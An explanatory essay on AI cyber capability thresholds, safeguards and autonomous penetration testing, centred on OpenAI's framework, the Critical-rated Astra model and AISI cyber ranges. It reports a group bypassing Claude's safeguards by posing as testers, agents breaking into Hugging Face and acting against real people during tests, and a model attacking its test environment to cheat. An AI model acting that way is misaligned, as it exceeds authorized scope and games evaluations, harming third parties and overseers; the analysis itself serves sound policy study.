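# How AI thresholds for automated cyberattacks affect penetration testing and automated defense

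## Cyber operations, authorized testing and safety frameworks

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. In *CHECK penetration testing*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares a test to a health check meant to catch high blood pressure while it is still treatable. AI models can now do much of the technical work for both testers and criminals. The companies that build the most capable models therefore measure how well each one can attack computers. They commit to stronger limits on a model and its use if its ability passes a stated level, which they call a capability threshold.

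Suppose an insurance company hires a tester to break into its network, under a contract that lists the machines she may attack and the two weeks in which she may do it. A criminal plans to copy customer records from another insurer with a similar network and demand money for them. Both ask the same AI model to help them find a way in from the internet, get administrator rights and see what else they can reach from there. Their requests can be worded identically, since the criminal can also claim to have a contract.

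In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, an account of an operation that its staff had found and stopped. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a Chinese state-sponsored group got past Claude's safety features by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own.

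### Flaws, exploits and patches

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software or its setup that lets a person do something the system should not allow. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 manual from the US standards agency NIST, describes the common kinds. Some come from carelessness, such as an insecure default setting that nobody changed. Others are in the code. A website may put whatever a visitor types into a database query without checking it, so a visitor who types a database command instead of a surname gets the database to run it. Or a program may fail to check the length of its input, so an overlong input carries code into memory, and that code runs with the program's own rights, which are often an administrator's.

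An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of a flaw. Even after a flaw is known, an expert can need a long time to develop a working exploit for it. A single exploit usually doesn't give complete control of a system, so attackers link exploits into chains. According to NIST, most penetration tests likewise look for combinations of flaws that together give more access than any one of them would.

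A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. The software's maintainers write it, and everyone who runs the software then has to install it. A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers don't know about, so no patch exists and even a company that installs every update immediately is open to attack. Attackers can sometimes work out an exploit by studying a published patch, as Anthropic pointed out in a 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, and then use the exploit on anyone who hasn't installed the patch yet.

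### The stages of an intrusion

Security professionals divide an attack into stages in several ways. MITRE, an American non-profit, lists 15 attacker goals in its ATT&CK catalogue. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the defense contractor Booz Allen, used seven stages to score AI models by how far they got through a live network. Five stages are enough to describe the work of the insurer's tester: reconnaissance, initial access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and the objective.

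Unlike a criminal, a penetration tester gets the client's approval before touching the network. The client's managers approve the test in writing and set its goals during what NIST calls the planning phase, before any testing begins. The tester and the client also agree in advance on rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes in a bulletin on the manual as the detailed guidelines and constraints for a test.

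*Reconnaissance* means gathering information to plan the attack. If the test is to imitate an outsider, the client gives the tester little more than a range of internet addresses. She searches the company's public web pages for staff names and contact details, then scans the addresses to learn which machines respond and what services they run. She notes the version numbers those services report and checks them against public databases of known flaws. A criminal would do all of this too, but NIST advises the tester to also check that every public address on the client's list belongs to the client, since a typing error could lead her to attack someone else's system.

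*Initial access* means getting into the network. The tester tries an exploit against a machine she can reach from outside, and if that fails she tries another flaw. She may not need software. According to NIST, many tests include calling the help desk, posing as an employee and asking for a new password, provided the client has agreed to this. Once inside, she may install further tools on the machine. Booz Allen treats this as a separate stage, the foothold, because without them an intruder who loses the connection has to start again.

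A tester who breaks into a first machine usually gets only an ordinary user's rights. Moving from there to an administrator's rights is called *privilege escalation*, and the tester may do it with a second flaw, this time in the operating system, or with a stolen password. Computers normally store a password as a hash, a scrambled version that can't simply be reversed. A cracking program hashes one guess after another until a result matches. Obtaining the hashes generally requires administrator rights on the machine that stores them, so a tester who has gained those rights on one computer can often recover valid passwords for others.

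With those she begins *lateral movement*, going from machine to machine towards systems that were never reachable from the internet. From each new computer she can see a part of the network that she could not see before, so she gathers more information and then attacks again. NIST draws this process as a loop between discovery and attack. Much of the skill lies in deciding which of many possible openings to try next, and an AI system that runs an intrusion without a person has to make the same decisions.

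The *objective* is whatever the intruder came for. In Booz Allen's version it is typically control of the domain, the central system that decides who may log in to what across the company. A criminal who gets that far copies the customer records and perhaps locks the originals, while a tester stops once she has shown that she could. NIST notes that a client can have the test end just before an action that would cause damage. IEEE's overview *Penetration Testing* describes the last technical phase as documenting what an attacker could have done from there. The tester then uses the evidence from the break-in to write a report, the product the client receives, which lists the flaws, rates the risk and explains how to fix them.

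Until those last steps, the two intrusions can be nearly identical in technical terms. Testers deliberately use real attackers' methods, because a test without them would be a poor measure of whether an attacker could get in. Anthropic draws the same conclusion about AI models. It says that gaining access, escalating privileges, moving laterally and writing exploits are everyday work for professionals, and that legitimate work differs in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Authorization here means permission from someone entitled to give it, for named systems, methods and dates.

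### The kinds of security work

Penetration testing is only one of the jobs that defenders do, and the others resemble an attack to very different degrees.

Vulnerability scanning is the mildest form of security testing. A program checks a company's machines for known flaws and reports any that may be present, without trying to exploit them. This makes scanning cheap and fairly safe, but it also produces many false alarms. A penetration tester exploits a flaw to confirm that it is real, which costs more and carries more risk. NIST warns that penetration tests may damage systems or disable them, and suggests that testing once a year may be enough, with cheaper scans in between. Much of the appeal of AI testers is that they could lower the cost of labor enough for a company to test far more often, though the risk of damage would remain.

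Red teaming goes a step further and imitates a particular kind of adversary, to find out whether the company's own staff notice and respond. In the exercises that the UK Ministry of Defence describes in Defence Digital's *Meet the hackers* (2022), a red team attacks while a blue team defends; in a purple team the two work together. A penetration tester can afford to be noisy if her job is only to list weaknesses, but a red team generally has to hide, so it needs techniques for evading detection that look especially bad out of context. (AI developers also say "red teaming" when they try to make a model misbehave. That is a different activity, with a model as the target instead of a network.)

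In a bug bounty, the ministry invites a group of outside hackers to attack one specific system over a set period and pays them for each flaw they find, with more money for more severe flaws. Like the hired tester, these hackers have real permission, but it is given to a group, and an individual hacker may have no employer or contract to cite as evidence of it.

Incident response begins after a break-in. Responders read logs and analyze the intruder's software to establish how the intruder got in and what they reached, then remove them and restore the systems. Patching covers both writing fixes and installing them on every affected system. Anthropic counts incident response and patch deployment as benign uses of its models, and penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties as high-risk ones. In practice, these categories overlap. Someone checking whether a patch works will often want to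 run the exploit against it, and automated patching, in which software finds a flaw, writes a fix and tests it, starts with the same search an attacker makes.

### Safety frameworks

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer sets out in advance which dangerous abilities it will test its most capable ("frontier") models for, and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI has its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework in September 2025. These frameworks began as voluntary promises but now overlap with law. In May 2026, OpenAI added a second framework to show how its practices line up with California's frontier AI act and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

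OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A break-in at one insurer would fall far below that level. The concern is that the same skill could be used against thousands of companies at once, or against a military or industrial system. OpenAI has other protections for lesser harms, but it bases the thresholds on catastrophic cases.

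Under the framework, OpenAI tests its own models and decides whether its own safeguards are adequate. It first tests the most a model can do, then compares the results with the two thresholds in each category, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

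A safeguard is any measure that limits misuse of the model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and run classifiers, which are separate models that label requests or answers and can block them. They monitor accounts for patterns of abuse and restrict who can use the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's framework also calls for protections against a model acting on its own without authorization.

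*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. The answers to these published problems may have been in the training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser onto the underlying computer, and combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. These trials are stronger evidence because they involved unknown flaws in hardened software, but they did not amount to a complete intrusion into a company that is defending itself.

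OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The 2025 framework had no standard for that case, and under it OpenAI was to halt development until it had specified one. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. It also stopped some training for two weeks, but that was because AI agents taking one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra refused 91.5% of the time on prompts designed to get around its refusals, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, which is one reason to have classifiers and monitoring in addition to refusals.

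OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), vetted organizations got the model first and ordinary subscribers were to follow within days, while the strongest cyber abilities stayed with a small group of trusted testers. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework behind the release decision.

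Evaluations measure what a model can do, and hired testers need much the same abilities as criminals, so safeguards that withhold those abilities from criminals can also withhold them from testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged before the release that its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities.

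## What the thresholds measure, and why permission is absent from them

Limits meant to stop criminals can also stop a hired tester. Capability thresholds trigger these limits, and OpenAI's thresholds describe attacks on computers without making an exception for attacks the owner has approved. The good reasons for leaving permission out mostly concern how a developer measures a model before anyone has used it. How much this hinders the insurer's tester depends on which safeguards the developer then chooses.

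### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The obvious bottleneck is skilled labor. If breaking into an insurer takes a trained intruder two weeks, a gang with three of them can attack about six insurers a month, and a model that does the work by itself would lift that limit. OpenAI names two ways in which a model could do this, and either is enough:

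- It automates "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". An end-to-end operation runs from the first reconnaissance to the final objective, here with little or no human direction. A hardened target is a system with current protections, such as prompt patching, access controls and monitoring.
- It automates "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", presumably flaws that would be of use in a real intrusion.

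The Critical threshold also has two alternatives:

- Given suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws and write "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". It has to do this without human intervention.
- The model can think up and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when the user supplies only a broad goal. "Get this insurer's customer records" would be such a goal.

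At the High threshold, OpenAI is concerned about an increase in existing kinds of attacks large enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders. At the Critical threshold, it is concerned about a new kind of attack that could let one person or group cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

Only one alternative in each pair concerns a complete operation. A model that only wrote exploits and never entered a network could still reach Critical. The thresholds are therefore relevant to people who look for and fix software flaws, as well as to penetration testers.

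OpenAI doesn't define "reasonably hardened" or "operationally relevant" in the framework. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a critical review from the month the framework came out, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and says the Critical one sounds extremely high. Stein-Perlman also objects to the word "automating", because a model might make human attackers far more productive well before it could replace them.

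OpenAI's later *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) partly answers that objection. It describes High models as ones that can write working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. Assisting with intrusions is a lower bar than automating them, but the exploit criterion looks higher than the framework's, which doesn't mention zero-days or good defenses in the corresponding passage. An outsider can't tell from the two texts exactly where High begins.

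### Whether version 2 still applies

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it seems not to have done so. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that goes beyond the current framework and promised to "evolve" it. When OpenAI made its decision about Astra on September 1, it used the two Critical alternatives from version 2 unchanged.

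OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes practices newer than the 2025 wording. No version 3 appears to have come out by then, so the 2025 wording still applies.

### Ability, added means, use and harm

A rule about dangerous AI can depend on what a model can do, how much it adds to what people could already do, what someone uses it for, or what harm results. Permission fits most easily into a rule about use, because whether a break-in is a service or a crime depends on whether the owner authorized it.

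Both of OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on a model's ability. For biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The cyber thresholds include no such comparison, although the phrase "existing bottlenecks" hints at one.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI considers what AI adds before and after it rates a model, rather than in the rating itself. Beforehand, it chooses to track a danger only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, without frontier AI. After the rating, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, say publicly that it is doing so, and stay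 more protective than the other developer. A model can therefore be rated High for something that a free open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, can also do, and the comparison affects only how OpenAI responds.

The legal texts put more weight on harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* merges the terms of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI into one definition of "systemic risk". The definition includes foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to over 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework.

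The same document describes the cyber part of systemic risk as enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". This description covers both the added capability and who receives it. The insurer's tester is not a malicious actor, so helping her is not the risk described. But the three tiers OpenAI uses to measure that risk don't mention malicious actors. The top tier repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. The middle tier repeats the High threshold and adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which could describe a criminal gang or a five-person testing firm equally well.

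OpenAI's passage on loss of control comes closest to making permission matter. It includes a model's autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Copying a client's records with the client's consent isn't theft, so under this definition an authorized test differs from a theft even if every command is the same.

| Text | What it depends on |
|---|---|
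| OpenAI's High and Critical cyber thresholds | What the model can do |
| OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry | What it adds to the tools of 2021 |
| Middle cyber tier in OpenAI's governance framework | What the model can do, and what it adds for small organizations |
| "Cyber offense" in the governance framework | What it adds for malicious actors |
| "Severe harm" and the casualty and loss figures for "systemic risk" | What harm results |
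| Crimes listed under loss of control | What the model does, judged as if a person had done it |
| Anthropic's lists of benign and high-risk security work | What someone uses the model for |

OpenAI's clauses are a poor guide to other companies' thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds shared features such as conditions for halting development, but notes that each policy reflects a distinct approach to risk. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and compares its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards to Anthropic's. But these borrowed procedures don't give OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta a common cyber threshold, so a model could cross one company's threshold without crossing another's.

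### How OpenAI judged Astra Critical

OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it declared Astra Critical less than seven months later. In August, when it could not yet rule out a Critical rating, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

The perfect ExploitBench score is the weakest of the test results behind the rating, because that benchmark uses known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones. The trials that experts ran on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system are much closer to what the threshold covers. OpenAI reports that in the browser trial, opening a single HTML file was enough to trigger Astra's chain of exploits.

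The browser trial corresponds to initial access and the operating-system trial to privilege escalation, each on a single machine. Both are relevant to the first Critical alternative, which concerns zero-day exploits. They provide little evidence about the second, for which tests on whole simulated networks are more relevant. OpenAI's summary also follows the first alternative, describing a model that, "with the right tools and access", can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

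That is a slightly weaker claim than "without human intervention", and one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. But under the framework, a rating is a judgment on all the evidence, and test scores only inform it. The judgment seems reasonable here. Security engineers pay close attention to browsers and operating systems, and if a model can break hardened versions of both, there is little reason to expect most other software to hold up better.

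The ability to find unknown flaws made Astra dangerous in these tests, but also useful. It found two zero-days in V8, which was evidence that it could attack software whose makers had no patch. OpenAI then began reporting both flaws to the maintainers, who needed to know about them to fix them.

OpenAI has since turned the same ability into a product for defenders. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026) introduces a model trained to find exploitable flaws, confirm them and help develop fixes. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model is a version of Astra, and it produced evidence for 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla released fixes. A model without this ability would have been safer to release, but it could not have helped Mozilla find these flaws.

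### Why the thresholds leave permission out

OpenAI's rating of a model doesn't depend on whether a user has a system owner's permission, because OpenAI rates the model before it has any outside users. To estimate what a determined adversary could get from the model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what people might achieve later. METR lists this kind of full-strength testing among the elements that developers' policies share.

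Writing permission into the threshold would also create a practical problem. OpenAI can't test its model by breaking into a stranger's bank, so it plans attacks only on its own systems or on copies of software it is free to examine. These tests are all authorized. If the threshold covered only unauthorized attacks, no properly run test could show that a model had crossed it, and OpenAI would have to wait for an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, or for a crime.

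OpenAI does test whether its models respect limits, but it treats this as part of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the cyber evaluation its agents were taking at the time. The test gave models a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is reassuring about what Astra will do on its own initiative, but it doesn't lower the cyber rating, because a model that stays within the scope its user sets can still do enormous damage if that scope is criminal.

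### The overbreadth argument

A rule is overbroad if it catches lawful conduct along with the unlawful conduct it is aimed at. The case for calling cyber thresholds overbroad has four premises:

1. The threshold describes an ability, whoever uses it.
2. Authorized testing needs that ability.
3. Crossing the threshold triggers stronger safeguards.
4. Safeguards act on requests, and a tester's request can look just like a criminal's.

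It follows that the safeguards will affect lawful requests.

The wording of OpenAI's thresholds supports the first premise. OpenAI defines its framework's cybersecurity category as the ability to help with both "cyberdefense and cyberoffense".

Some authorized testing needs the ability the thresholds measure. OpenAI says that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques", and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, makes the same point about finding flaws and exploiting them. But a good deal of security work falls outside that overlap. Nobody needs a High model to install patches or read logs. The insurer's tester works mostly with known flaws and stolen passwords, and if she decides each step herself, she doesn't need a model that can run a whole operation. A researcher who looks for unknown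 flaws in browsers, however, needs something very close to what the first Critical alternative describes.

Safeguards apply to the model regardless of which of its abilities someone is using, so a tester may run into them even when asking for help that a much weaker model could give. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might interrupt legitimate tasks that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity, as well as long-running agent tasks. If the checks can interrupt those tasks, they can also interrupt a routine penetration test.

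Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards, and OpenAI requires some of them for a High model even before large-scale internal use. It may also act early. Since December 2025 it has planned as though each new model could be High, and it reports in the governance framework that it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it couldn't rule that out.

The threshold doesn't determine how strict the safeguards will be. The framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but as Stein-Perlman pointed out, that phrase doesn't specify a level of assurance. One company applying the standard in good faith might block every request for an exploit, while another might block very few. Some required measures, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, don't affect a tester's requests.

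The premise that safeguards act on requests is the weakest, because it is true of refusals and many classifiers but not of every safeguard. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes a wider range. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data or change the model's behavior after training. Once the model is in use, they can monitor it and control who has access. Testing before release informs these choices, including the conditions of release. Access control acts on people, and monitoring can follow an account over weeks. Refusals can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests, which are equally useful to a tester and an attacker, when they come from users the company has flagged as high risk.

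A defender of the thresholds can object to the whole argument on the grounds that thresholds classify models and do not forbid any use of them. OpenAI's framework does not prohibit penetration tests or require the company to refuse help with them, so the complaint should go to whoever designs the safeguards.

This is a correct reading of the text, and OpenAI's products support it. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are both rated Critical, but OpenAI restricts advanced security work in Astra for ordinary subscribers and offers GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers for that work. If the threshold blocked lawful testing, it would do so in both models. The safeguards cause the difference, so whether the conclusion of the overbreadth argument holds depends on the fourth premise.

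The thresholds still matter because they decide which models get strict safeguards, which is why some critics would rather reword them. They also influence which safeguards a company chooses. A company that has promised to prevent severe harm, but can't tell whether a user has a contract, has a reason to refuse requests when in doubt. OpenAI concedes that no system could guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse without "severely impacting defensive uses".

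### Three ways to show that misuse is limited

OpenAI does consider who the user is when it states what its safeguards are for. It wrote that Astra's safeguards must keep "malicious actors" from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems and from carrying out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. This restates the Critical threshold in slightly different words, but applies it only to certain people.

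OpenAI's framework lists three claims the company can make to show that it has sufficiently limited misuse. OpenAI must cover every plausible route to severe harm with at least one of them.

*Robustness* is the claim that users can't get the dangerous help from the model at all. OpenAI can train the model to refuse, remove specific knowledge from it, and harden it against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. To check the claim, it can pay outsiders to find jailbreaks or measure how much effort its own experts need to find one. Robustness doesn't distinguish between users, so if it fully blocks help with exploit development, it blocks that help for the insurer's tester too.

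With *usage monitoring*, OpenAI accepts that the model will sometimes help with harmful tasks, but claims it can catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. Automated monitors check requests, answers and patterns of use, staff review the worrying cases, and the company bans accounts. This is somewhat better for testers, since one person attacking one insurer for two weeks is far from a catastrophe. But a competent test looks like the early stage of a real intrusion, so unless a reviewer knows about the contract, the tester may lose her account halfway through.

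*Trust-based access* is the claim that the people who get the ability won't use it to cause severe harm. OpenAI's examples include checking customers' identities, relying on established relationships, setting different usage rules for different customers, and widening access gradually. The model can keep its full ability and use it for the people OpenAI has given access. OpenAI can therefore meet its own standard and still help a tester write an exploit, without the framework needing an exception for penetration testing.

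OpenAI offers less evidence for its claim about trust-based access than for its claims about robustness and monitoring. The framework lists several ways to test whether the robustness and monitoring safeguards work, but only one for trust-based access, which is to let in a wider group and watch carefully for abuse. That test could reveal a dishonest customer only after the customer had received the ability. A stolen account raises the same problem, since OpenAI would treat the thief as the trusted owner.

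The framework also gives these examples only for High models, and a mistake about a single customer matters more when the model can find zero-days in hardened software. OpenAI says explicitly that neither restricted knowledge nor vetted access would be enough without other layers. Trust-based access can stop a group like the one that posed as a security firm to get Claude's help only if the developer checks who its customers are and what they have permission to attack. A plausible story in the prompt isn't proof of either.

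## Autonomous penetration testing

Suppose a developer has checked the insurer's tester and her contract, and gives her access to a model's full capabilities. She can ask the model for advice or let it choose and run each step of the test. A system that chooses and runs the steps is an autonomous testing agent. The more of the job it can do, the closer its model comes to OpenAI's thresholds.

### How a testing agent works

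A language model by itself only produces text. A program around it, usually called a scaffold, turns some of that text into actions. The scaffold gives the model its goal, a list of machines it may access and a set of tools. The model drafts a plan and selects a tool, such as a network scanner. The scaffold runs the tool and returns the output to the model, which revises the plan if necessary and selects the next tool.

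The tools can be quite basic. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models little more than a command line and a way to run Python programs for most interactive tasks. They work mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. Long jobs are harder to support because a model can take in only so much text at once. When the record of an agent's work passed 130,000 tokens (fragments of words), their scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. A single attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks could run to 100 million tokens.

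*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) introduces ARTEMIS, an agent that divides the loop among several models. It first writes a long to-do list. A supervisor model works through the list and starts sub-agents, each with task-specific instructions and reminders to stay in scope. The supervisor reads their logs, keeps notes and decides what to try next. If it decides it has finished before time runs out, ARTEMIS summarizes the work so far and starts a new session.

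A client also needs proof that the flaws are real. When the supervisor submits a finding, a separate part of ARTEMIS checks that the flaw is plausible, within scope and not a duplicate. It then tries to reproduce the flaw, and sends the finding back if it can't. Once it has reproduced the flaw, it rates the severity and writes the report.

A tester might let the agent scan freely but require her approval before it tries an exploit, moves to another machine or does anything that could take a system down. ARTEMIS ran without approval at each step, but a researcher watched every run and could stop it by killing the process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. The university's IT staff also watched. Such precautions are reasonable, since AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents in a July 2026 cyber test that took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

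### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

AISI first tested models with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were too simple and gave little evidence of how a model would cope with monitoring. AISI therefore started building cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must move through.

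One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos did better and also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial systems, in three of ten attempts.

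AISI had deliberately built an attack route into The Last Ones, and the network had no defenders or defensive software. A model could set off any number of alarms without penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows login systems, for the company's corporate, management and research parts. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on each machine that detects and blocks attacks. AISI did not deliberately build in a route for an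 attack. The models started with a connection to the network but no password, and their goal was to get administrative control of the research systems. AISI gave them no further guidance on how to do it.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
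| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing for each solution, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. As Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI tested a pre-release version of the model. Its cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary subscriber could get it to do.

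How the Astra models got through matters at least as much as their scores. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its earlier ranges. OpenAI's trials on a browser and an operating system had shown that Astra could break individual hardened programs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds evidence that Astra can move across a whole network without human help.

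### The limits of simulated networks

Zero Energy had automatic protections but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and remove the intruder. Most of the successful runs lasted many hours, and GPT-6 Astra's typical run lasted nearly two days. On a monitored network, defenders would have had a long time to notice the attack.

Some evidence suggests that AI models are weak at evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports an average success rate of 100% on individual network-attack tasks but only 52% on evasion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evasion, so Astra improved little on evasion despite large gains elsewhere. Irregular also concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

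That conclusion is hard to reconcile with AISI's view that Zero Energy supports a Critical rating for both Astra models. The disagreement may come partly from different ideas of what counts as hardened. AISI had to turn off some Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they didn't work well in the simulation. It also used software patches from before September 2026. Zero Energy was well protected compared with The Last Ones, but a careful company could have protected it better.

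A misconfigured router also made the task easier than AISI intended, because it let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into outward-facing machines. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI describes this as a position of assumed compromise, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test starting from outside and from inside the network separately in the next version.

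Zero Energy was harder to attack than real networks in some ways. It had no employees to deceive, none of the forgotten old systems that build up in most companies, and fewer possible ways in because it was small. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the agent might improve the results. Two models can take over a well-run network that nobody is watching, but the tests do not show how they would do against an alert security team.

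Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue for tests that include defenders because simpler tests have become too easy. Their earlier study at RAND, a research organization, gave people 2025 chatbots and eight hours to solve a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and hardly anyone solved the harder ones. In 2026, the agent Claude Code solved each puzzle in under an hour. Defenders who fight back would make a test more realistic but also more expensive, and its results would be harder to compare with those of other tests because they would depend on the defenders' skill.

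### ARTEMIS on a live university network

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran their comparison on the live network of a large university's computer science department, which had about 8,000 machines. They tested ten security professionals, who were paid $2,000 each, six existing agents, and two versions of ARTEMIS. The professionals had student-level accounts and could spend up to ten hours actively working. Each ARTEMIS run lasted 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. The researchers scored confirmed flaws by severity and technical difficulty, and gave more credit for exploiting a flaw than for only verifying it.

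The better version of ARTEMIS, which used models from several companies, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. The other version, which used only GPT-5, beat five professionals, and six of its 11 findings were valid. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings.

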